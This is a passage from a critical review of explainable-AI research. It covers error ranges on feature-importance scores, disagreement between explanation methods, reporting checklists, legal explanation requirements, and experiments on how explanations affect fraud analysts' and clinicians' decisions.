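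Two other approaches put ranges on summaries of many predictions. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) develops confidence intervals for the average size of a feature's SHAP values. These intervals describe the process that generated the data, not one fitted model, so they suit a medical researcher better than someone debugging software. *φ-Table* (2025) uses SHAP to choose features, fits a simple regression to the model's outputs using those features, and reports standard errors and p-values for the coefficients. The standard errors and p-values don't account for the possibility that another run of SHAP would choose different features.

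### A sure prediction can have an unsure explanation

The error range on an importance score is different from the uncertainty of the prediction, though the two are easy to confuse. Alice's refusal was a confident prediction with an unstable explanation. Conversely, a simple additive model might give an applicant a 50% chance of defaulting, which is as uncertain as a yes/no prediction can be, while the software calculates each feature's contribution exactly.

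Some methods instead explain why a prediction is uncertain. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) divides the width of a conformal prediction interval among the features. A high score for income means that income contributes to the prediction's uncertainty, not that its importance is uncertain. The two kinds of uncertainty can coincide in special cases. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes a method that explains the same prediction with several models and treats the variation in a feature's scores as its contribution to the prediction's uncertainty. This works only for explanation methods whose scores are linear in the prediction and add up in the right way.

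Even experts mistake an explanation's uncertainty for the uncertainty of the model's prediction. One participant in the evaluation of *FINCH* did so, and the different meanings of "uncertainty" initially confused others. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), shaded confidence regions were the least successful part of the explanation charts. Two participants misread a region despite a note that a larger region meant more uncertainty.

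### What people do with displayed uncertainty

Most evidence on how people respond to such displays is about uncertainty in predictions, not in importance scores. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026), five medical experts judged a model's classifications of nine blood cells, each shown with an uncertainty score. The model got six of the cells wrong, and the experts agreed with it in 12 of their 30 responses to those six. The paper concludes that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent over-reliance.

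But three of the six wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, so an expert who accepted one of those may have been following the score. The paper doesn't break down the 12 responses by uncertainty level, and the study had no comparison group without scores, so it can't show whether the scores helped.

The experts then saw which parts of the image had made the model uncertain. Their confidence tended to rise for correct classifications and fall for wrong ones with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong classifications with low uncertainty, and in four responses confidence in the mistake rose. The experts said the highlighted parts matched their own doubts. In the paper's example of a useful explanation, a lung cancer model's uncertainty came mainly from the entry "smoker: yes", and an oncologist responded that the model needed data on how much the man smoked.

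*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences with 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who plan shifts. Each participant used three versions of the forecasts: plain lines, lines with shaded bands showing the 95% range, and lines with both the bands and a record of past forecasts. The scores below, where 1 is perfect, combine the share of the days a participant named that were correct with the share of all correct days that the participant named.

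| Task | Lines only | With bands | Bands and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Find days with the lowest care needs | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Find days with the most absences | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Find the least uncertain forecast of care needs | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Find the most uncertain forecast of absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in decisions (1–7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

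Participants often looked for the peak of the band when they should have looked for its widest point, even after reading a note on how to interpret the band. The bands also lowered participants' confidence but did not significantly change how well they did the other tasks. Participants scored low on the uncertainty questions, so confusion is a more likely cause of the drop in confidence than appropriate caution about forecasts they recognised as doubtful.

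Some participants who understood the bands still didn't see their purpose. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested scheduling spare staff when the forecast of absences was very uncertain. The researchers had drawn the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the study tests whether people can read such bands, not whether real ones would improve a hospital's schedules.

A larger study, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025), asked 196 people to judge models that recognise handwritten digits. All saw accuracy figures, and 100 also saw a map of the whole dataset that marked uncertain cases, with example images. Those 100 compared two models with the same accuracy figures and had less trust in the one whose map showed more uncertainty, by 0.60 points on a six-point scale.

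In a separate comparison, the accuracy figures alone shifted trust by 0.58 towards the model that did better on new data. People who had the map were not significantly more satisfied with their explanation than people who had only the figures, and they didn't trust it significantly more. Some found the map's background colours confusing.

The result shows that people respond to a display of uncertainty. Newen and colleagues also take it as evidence that the map helps people adjust their trust, but showing that trust became better calibrated would also require showing that the less trusted model deserved less trust. They trained that model without a technique that usually helps models handle new data, but they gave both models the same accuracy figures and did not measure whether participants relied on the right predictions.

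None of these studies tested whether error ranges on importance scores lead to better decisions. The nurses' difficulties suggest that adding a bar to the chart won't be enough. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend replacing bands with colour-coded risk categories or written warnings. BayesLIME could support a similar warning, because its posterior draws show how often income scores higher than debt. If income scores higher in close to half the draws, the software could display a warning that it can't rank the two.

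## Conflicting explanations and what should be reported with each one

An error range covers the variation within a single method. Many practitioners run several methods on the same prediction, and these methods can rank different features highest even when each one's scores are precise. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022, published in a journal in 2024), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often this happens and what people do about it.

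Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. All but one said that the methods' scores aren't comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns Shapley values. The data scientists compare the top five to ten features instead, and the researchers based their measures of agreement on what the data scientists look for.

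| What the data scientists compare | Raised by | Measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which features are at the top | 21 of 25 | Share of the top $k$ features that appear in both lists |
| Whether each top feature counts for or against the outcome | 19 of 25 | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign |
| The order of the top features | 18 of 25 | Share that hold the same position in both lists |
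| The order of particular features, such as salary and credit score | 16 of 25 | Share of pairs in the same order, or the correlation between the two rankings |

A sixth measure counts only the top features that match in both position and sign.

### How often six methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. They ran the methods that rely on sampling until more samples hardly changed the scores, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended, so sampling error explains little of the disagreement between the methods.

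For a neural network trained on the COMPAS rearrest data, 14 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods produced feature rankings that were negatively correlated for some defendants. Agreement was lower on news articles, where in most comparisons fewer than 10% of the top 11 words held the same position in both methods' rankings. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same large segments of each picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

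Some of these measures need a comparison with chance. The COMPAS data have only seven features, and the main comparison used the top five. Two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average and at least 60%. The paper treats a disagreement as more than trivial when agreement falls below 75%, so even a pair that passes may have little in common. The measure of position can instead exaggerate disagreement. If two lists differ only because one feature moves from first place to last, no feature keeps its position and the agreement is zero. Krishna and colleagues found slightly less disagreement with less strict versions of their measures.

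### How data scientists choose between explanations

In a second study, 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, looked at five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. The researchers had picked pairs that conflicted strongly, and 68% of responses said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was shown and gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, only 7.0% of the times.

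Participants' reasons for choosing one explanation over another had little to do with the model. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third cited a match with the participant's intuition, and 23% cited the suitability of LIME and SHAP for tabular data. Choosing by intuition is risky because it favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. A data scientist who expects prior convictions to matter most will reject an explanation that shows the network relying on race, even if that explanation is right.

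The paper reports that 86% of the 14 respondents who said they had encountered conflicting explanations at work used ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve the conflicts. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method, and two used a measure of how well the explanation fits the model.

### When both explanations are correct

One of the interviewed data scientists had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and thought that only the first could justify trusting the model. But both explanations could have been correct. Suppose a linear model raises the risk score for each past bankruptcy, and its developers have scaled the inputs so that each feature's average is zero. An applicant with no bankruptcies then has a negative value for that feature. The gradient is positive because a bankruptcy would raise her score, while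 gradient × input is negative because having none lowers her score relative to the average.

The same reasoning explains why Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement between SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, and between integrated gradients and gradient × input, but much less across the two pairs. On a linear model, SmoothGrad equals the plain gradient because it averages gradients, and integrated gradients equals gradient × input if the baseline is zero.

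Shapley values can also conflict with each other, depending on how the software fills in absent features. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, an exact copy of $x_1$. Both features equal 1 for this applicant and have a mean of 0. The software can draw an absent feature's value either independently of the known features or conditionally on them.

| Features known | Average output, independent draws | Average output, conditional draws |
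|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent draws, $x_1$ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and $x_2$ never adds anything, so the scores are 1 and 0. With conditional draws, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores 0.5.

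From the scores of 1 and 0, an engineer can see which input the model uses, and so that the prediction would not change if $x_2$ were lost. The scores of 0.5 and 0.5 show how much each input reveals about the output. An auditor may need the second pair to find out whether a lender's decisions are correlated with a characteristic that the model never uses directly.

Scores from independent draws can also mislead, because they depend on how the model responds to combinations of feature values that never occur. A model that returns $2x_1 - x_2$ gives the same output as the first model for every real applicant, because the two features are always equal. Its scores with independent draws are 2 and −1, which suggest that $x_2$ counts against the applicant, while its conditional scores are still 0.5 and 0.5.

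Sarpong and Commey point out that TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, has both an independent and an approximately conditional setting. Two analysts can therefore use the same software on the same model and get different scores. Scores from integrated gradients also depend on the baseline. For a model that returns $x_1x_2$ and the input (1, 1), the method splits the credit equally if the baseline is (0, 0), but gives all of it to $x_2$, the only feature that changes, if the baseline is (1, 0).

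Before calling two methods inconsistent, Sarpong and Commey would check three things:

1. Both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. They use the same baseline and fill in absent features in the same way.
3. Neither has a large approximation error, judged against a run with a bigger computing budget.

Many of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues counted would fail the second check. They can still do harm, because the people in both studies treated the methods as competing answers to the same question.

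### Averaging the scores or retraining the model

Averaging can settle a conflict between explanations when the methods estimate the same quantity with independent random errors, as repeated runs of KernelSHAP do, but not when they estimate different quantities. In the copied-feature example, the two sets of scores average to 0.75 and 0.25, which describes neither which features the model uses nor how much information each feature carries. An average also depends on which methods the analyst includes. Adding SmoothGrad to the plain gradient, for example, largely counts the same method twice.

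Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, object to averaging ranks across methods and to reporting only the top features that the methods share, because neither involves investigating why the methods differ. Picking the method that does best on a faithfulness test isn't straightforward either. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* warns that the number of these tests leaves users unsure how to proceed.

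*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more about it. According to Laberge and colleagues, this tends to make a neural network more linear. The methods then agree because the model has become simpler, which may be worthwhile if the model stays accurate. This approach can't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

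### Splitting the data into regions

Laberge and colleagues trace one source of disagreement to interactions, meaning effects that depend on several features together. Any model can be written as a constant, a separate function of each feature, and a remainder for the interactions:

$$h(x) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i) + \text{interactions}$$

In the earlier loan example, this gives 0.60 = 0.20 + (0.15 + 0.10) + 0.15. Three common methods treat the last 0.15, the interaction between income and debt, differently. Partial dependence averages the model's output with one feature fixed. Permutation importance, in the form used here, measures how the output changes when random values replace a feature.

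| Method | What happens to the shared 0.15 | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Neither feature gets it | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| SHAP | Each feature gets half | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| Permutation importance | Each feature gets all of it | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Without interactions, the three methods would give the same scores. Laberge and colleagues therefore look for regions of the data in which the model has few interactions. They grow a small decision tree that repeatedly splits the data on one feature. In one version, each split minimises the average squared gap between the model and its additive part:

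$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(h(x) - h_0 - \sum_i h_i(x_i)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

They then explain the model separately in each region, using only data from that region as the baseline.

The paper's simplest example is a model that returns $x_0$ when $x_1$ is at least 0 and returns $x_2$ otherwise. Over the whole dataset, the three methods disagree strongly about the importance of $x_1$. The tree splits the data at $x_1 = 0.02$, very close to the true boundary. In each region, the methods then agree that essentially one feature matters. The role of $x_1$ is now visible in the tree, as the condition that decides which rule applies. The paper also reports that well-chosen regions can increase agreement for random forests and gradient-boosted trees on six real datasets.

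This is a better remedy than averaging because it removes a cause of the conflict and shows the reader where the model's behaviour changes. But it covers only these three methods, all of which fill in absent features independently. In the copied-feature example, the model has no interactions, so the three methods already agree on 1 and 0 and the tree would not split. The conditional scores would still be 0.5 and 0.5, so their conflict with the other three methods would remain.

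The theory also concerns distances between scores, while the data scientists in the interviews cared about their order, which can differ even when the scores are very close. And each region has its own baseline, so an applicant needs to know that her scores now compare her with similar applicants instead of with everyone to read them correctly.

### A checklist of ten items

The remaining option is to keep the different methods and state what each explanation measures. Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist for this in July 2026. The last column summarises their example, a set of TreeSHAP scores for a credit model.

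| | What to report | Credit example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the exact output explained | Boosted trees; probability of default |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing before display | 14 columns of the dataset |
| 3 | The baseline | 1,000 rows of training data |
| 4 | How the method fills in or alters features | Independent draws |
| 5 | The path or sampling scheme | Exact calculation from the trees |
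| 6 | Which mathematical properties the method has and lacks | Scores add up to the prediction, among others |
| 7 | Approximation error, number of samples and random seeds | No sampling error |
| 8 | Whether scores change when the model's weights are randomised, or a similar check | Similarity below 0.1 |
| 9 | Measures of faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10 | Known ways the method can fail here | Income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated |

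Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the output's response to small random changes in the input. The full description of item 9 calls for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, but the credit example gives only the first. Since the list's own example is incomplete, busy practitioners will probably leave out parts of items too.

Items 3 and 4 would resolve the copied-feature conflict, because a reader who knows how the software filled in the absent features can tell which of the two sets of scores she has. Error ranges belong in item 7. The list suits researchers who want to reproduce a result, but a loan applicant would get little from it. She needs a sentence or two, such as "These scores compare you with the average applicant. They do not show what would happen if your income changed."

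Sarpong and Commey base their list on mathematical results and documented failures, and offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. They show that a score without this information is ambiguous, but not that readers will use the information. People in the nurse-scheduling and census studies misread displays despite having a note or a tutorial, which is discouraging. But neither study compared people who had a statement of the baseline with people who didn't, so they give no direct evidence that such a statement changes what readers do. The choice of method may also matter less to decisions than to the scores, which is why researchers have tested eight definitions of Shapley values with fraud analysts.

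### What NIST and the EU's Court of Justice require

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets out proposals for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first two principles are that a system should provide explanations and that its intended users should understand them. The third, explanation accuracy, is that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the process that produced it. This is close to faithfulness, and is separate from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can correctly explain how it reached a wrong decision.

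The principle leaves room for judgement, since Phillips and colleagues accept that a short explanation may omit details that only experts need. They also note that researchers are still developing ways to measure accuracy. The principle doesn't settle every conflict between methods either. For example, a score of 0.5 for a feature that the model never reads is correct if it is labelled as a measure of what the feature reveals about the output, even though it seems to misdescribe the model's process.

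The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. A program that identifies birds should report that it found no bird in a picture of an apple, or that a photograph is too blurry to identify the species. These limits apply only to the model's answers, so a system could respect all of them and still display importance scores without reporting their baseline.

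European law gives some people an enforceable right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but cited trade secrecy and disclosed no more. The information it gave her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

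The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she could contest the result. The word "actually" rules out an explanation that is merely plausible. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used, however complex the calculation is.

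Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The ruling doesn't prescribe a method, but this suggestion favours changing the input and running the model again over using a SHAP chart, which wouldn't provide this information.

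Even then, changing one fact at a time can mislead. If two facts were each enough for a refusal, neither would appear to matter, as with the bird's beak and tail, so the company would have to change both at once.

A short explanation is also hard for its recipient to check. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the explanation she was given. The Court of Justice didn't require all of that, but it held that a company citing trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. That could at least let someone with access to the real calculation compare it with the explanation.

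## Fraud analysts deciding with and without explanations

A stated baseline tells a reader which kind of Shapley value she has, but the kind may not affect her decision. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* with eight definitions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in absent features. Thirty-seven people reviewed 3,735 cases, some with an explanation and some without.

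### One screen for every definition

The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, two kinds of credit, incomes and maternal health. For each case, reviewers saw a model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short reasons generated from those values, such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look through the case's data. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing.

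Only the content of the bars and reasons changed between definitions, so chart style could not have caused a difference in results, whereas it might have in the 2020 comparison of GAM and SHAP plots. Reviewers saw the definitions in random order without knowing which was in use. The analysis adjusted for the dataset, the reviewer's experience and how uncertain or wrong the model was.

Explanations can also differ because the programs for different definitions use different approximations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore trained a neural network for each definition to produce its scores in one step, and compared the results with long runs of KernelSHAP. The top feature matched about 90% of the time for two definitions, but only 63% for the conditional definition and 53% for the counterfactual one. The paper attributes the differences between explanations to the definitions and not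 to approximation error, but the low match rates make that doubtful for the conditional and counterfactual definitions.

### More confidence, no measurable gain in accuracy

The table gives the results as odds ratios. For confidence and accuracy, a value above 1 means better odds than without an explanation. The odds ratios for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| Definition | How it fills in an absent feature | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
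|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | With zero | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean baseline | With the average | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | With any value in a fixed range, all equally likely | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | With values taken together from another case | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Joint-marginal | With each value drawn separately | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | With values from cases like this one in the known features | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
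| Counterfactual | With values from cases altered to change the model's output | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Filtered conditional | With values from cases whose scores fall in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline definitions. If half of the decisions made without an explanation had strong confidence, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to about 61%. The abstract overstates the result by describing the increase as consistent across explanations, since the uniform definition hardly changed confidence. The two largest increases came from the two definitions that the neural networks approximated worst, so people became more confident while reading bars that often had the wrong feature at the top, even by the definition's own standard.

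None of the accuracy results differed reliably from 1, but they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the conditional definition runs from about 0.68 to 1.44, so if people were right 80% of the time without explanations, their accuracy with them could be anywhere from 73% to 85%. The study therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Explanations did not save time either. A typical review took about 16% longer with the zero baseline and 11% longer with the uniform definition, although the paper describes the effect on review time as negligible.

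Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, or over-reliance on machines. Their results fit that concern but don't establish it. Analysts can feel more confident without following the model more often, and the paper doesn't report how often they accepted its wrong scores with and without an explanation. Some may have been too cautious at first, and a three-point scale can't show whether their confidence was justified.

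Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and only one of the five datasets concerned fraud. The professionals were faster in a typical review but not detectably more accurate. The study tested one screen and one family of explanations, so it can't show that a different display or kind of explanation would fail. Five of the seven authors work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and outsiders can't check the company's fraud data. But the company had little to gain from this result, and the authors have released the review records, the code and the other data.

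### The best-scoring definitions were the least clear

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also compared what reviewers reported with five measures of explanation quality that software can compute without involving people.

| Measure | What a good explanation should do | Best definition | Its clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Rank features so that removing the top ones quickly makes the model uncertain | Zero baseline | 0.57 |
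| Insertion | Rank features so that restoring the top ones quickly makes the model certain again | Filtered conditional | 0.68 |
| Sensitivity | Change little when the input changes slightly | Uniform | 0.79 |
| Contrastivity | Differ between cases that the model decides differently | Filtered conditional | 0.68 |
| Sparsity | Give most of the importance to a few features | Filtered conditional | 0.68 |

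Sparsity is the simplest to calculate:

$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i \phi_i^2}}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. If one feature has a score of 0.4 and the other three have zero, the result is 1. If all four have 0.1, it is 2. Lower values mean a more concentrated explanation.

The three definitions that ranked first on these measures were the only ones that people found less clear than average. With only eight definitions, this could be a coincidence, so the researchers also compared individual reviews. None of the measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Concentrated explanations were associated with lower confidence, although many researchers assume that shorter explanations are easier to understand. The researchers did not test whether the measures predicted accuracy, and there was little to predict because accuracy did not differ reliably between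 definitions.

The result undermines the use of these measures to decide which explanation will help people. They may still be useful for debugging, as the paper says. Deletion is supposed to test faithfulness, and a faithful explanation can be confusing. A measure's failure to predict confidence is also not a serious fault when greater confidence doesn't come with greater accuracy.

Language models are another substitute for human participants. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 language models adapted versions of five experiments that other researchers had run with people, to see whether the models would rank the explanations in the same order. In one experiment, 70 healthcare professionals had used three kinds of dashboard to improve a model's training data. Twelve of the 14 language models tended towards the human ranking, but the agreement was clearly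 better than none for only five. Kenny and colleagues note that rankings are fragile when the human results are close together. That would be a serious problem for comparing the eight Shapley definitions, because language models would still rank them even if none affected accuracy.

### Two earlier experiments with three analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues at Feedzai tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, who approved or declined real orders from an online retailer. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with a model's score, then both with an explanation.

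Seeing the model's score made the analysts faster but less accurate. With the score alone, they were right about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve, since half of the transactions in the experiment were fraudulent. Adding explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They used the actual fraud rate of 15% and let analysts refer doubtful orders to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

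Accuracy is a poor measure at that fraud rate, because someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time. The researchers therefore estimated the revenue lost through mistakes. By their figures, approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, and blocking a genuine one of the same value costs $80.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 | Sure of decision, 2022 |
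|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 | 12% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 | 24% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 | 33% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 | 36% |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 | – |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 | – |

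The score now made the analysts faster and more accurate. Explanations slowed them down again without significantly changing accuracy or lost revenue, and the fake explanations did about as well as the real ones. Analysts reported less confidence with the fake explanations and rated the information as much poorer, but they didn't refer more orders to a senior colleague.

Everyone went through the conditions in the same order, so practice could have affected the results. Practice normally makes people faster, which makes the slowdown after the score-only condition more convincing. Practice also can't fully explain the rise in confidence, because confidence fell in the last condition, when the explanations were fake.

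Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, so they learn little from an explanation. The choice of cases may also matter. The retailer automatically approves orders with low scores and declines those with high scores, so analysts mainly see the ones in between, where the model's predictions are least certain. Listing the features behind one of these scores can't add the evidence that the model lacked.

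These experiments and the 2026 study are not fully independent, since Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro co-wrote all three. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), which reports an earlier experiment on a similar task, also found no significant change in accuracy after people saw SHAP values. Apart from the data itself, participants relied mainly on the model's confidence score.

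### Trials in which explanations improved diagnoses

Many medical studies show a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing a model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map raised it another 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

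Two recent trials found that explanations gave a benefit over predictions alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images of moles and melanomas. Their average accuracy was 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with an explanation that named the visual signs of melanoma and outlined them on the image. The difference is about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

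A 2024 study of an earlier version of this system found no significant gain, and neither did a reanalysis in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). Chanda and colleagues point to several changes that might explain the new result. The model was more accurate, the dermatologists had fewer extra questions to answer, and the system showed only the explanation with the highest confidence instead of all of them.

However, the dermatologists always saw the explanations in the second round, at least two weeks after judging the same images without them. The researchers argue that doctors rarely remember such images, but a second look or more practice could still have helped. A group that saw plain predictions twice would have shown whether it did.

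The dermatologists may also have improved mainly by agreeing with the model more. In the 753 diagnoses with usable eye-tracking data, they disagreed with the model 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. Since only two diagnoses were possible, these figures suggest that most of the gain came from accepting correct advice more often, and little from rejecting wrong advice.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to different kinds of advice from GPT-4, now an old language model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases. Those given step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those given only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

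Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its diagnoses, which were right in 80% of cases instead of 75%. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong. That restriction left fewer cases in which advice could make a difference.

In Spitzer and colleagues' study, when both the model's diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with a diagnosis alone. They did much worse with a list of five possible diagnoses, following the wrong first suggestion 80% of the time. The researchers believe the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes, but their figures give little evidence that it helped more than a diagnosis alone.

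In both trials, the explanations referred to things a doctor can check, such as a visible sign on the skin or a step in an argument. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar reason for using heatmaps in visual inspection: they direct experts to the relevant part of the image. A fraud analyst who reads that a feature raised the score has less to check, because the feature's value was already on the screen. This is a plausible reason for the different results, but no trial has compared the two kinds of explanation on the same task.

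Explanations may simply make people follow advice more often, which helps whenever the model is better than they are. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* largely attributes non-experts' improved accuracy at judging moles in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study to this effect. Studies that use only correct advice can't measure the harm this does when the model is wrong. For example, the strep throat trial in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported a benefit but never gave participants a wrong diagnosis.

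### Explanations of a deliberately biased model

Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to see a model's predictions with or without image explanations. The clinicians used notes, test results and chest X-rays to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased.

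| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without any model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations of the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Many clinicians followed the models' advice even though the explanations showed the fault. With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point improvement would not have made up for the harm the biased predictions did.

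## Interfaces that make users judge or check before they accept

Many clinicians in the *JAMA* trial followed a biased model even though its explanations pointed to irrelevant features. They may not have thought about the explanations, or they may have felt that checking them was not worth the effort. An interface could address the first problem by making people think before they accept advice, and the second by making the advice easier to check.

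### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) starts from the theory that people make most decisions by rules of thumb and reason carefully only occasionally, because careful reasoning takes effort. On this view, users form a general impression of how good the system is instead of evaluating each explanation, and the mere presence of explanations can improve that impression. Doctors interrupt such habits with checklists and diagnostic time-outs, a technique called cognitive forcing.

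The researchers tried three forcing designs on a nutrition task. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. Each choice came from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much each would reduce the carbohydrate and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

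| Condition | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | Only the photograph and the lists |
| Explanation | The suggestion and explanation immediately |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand (forcing) | The suggestion and explanation only after clicking a button |
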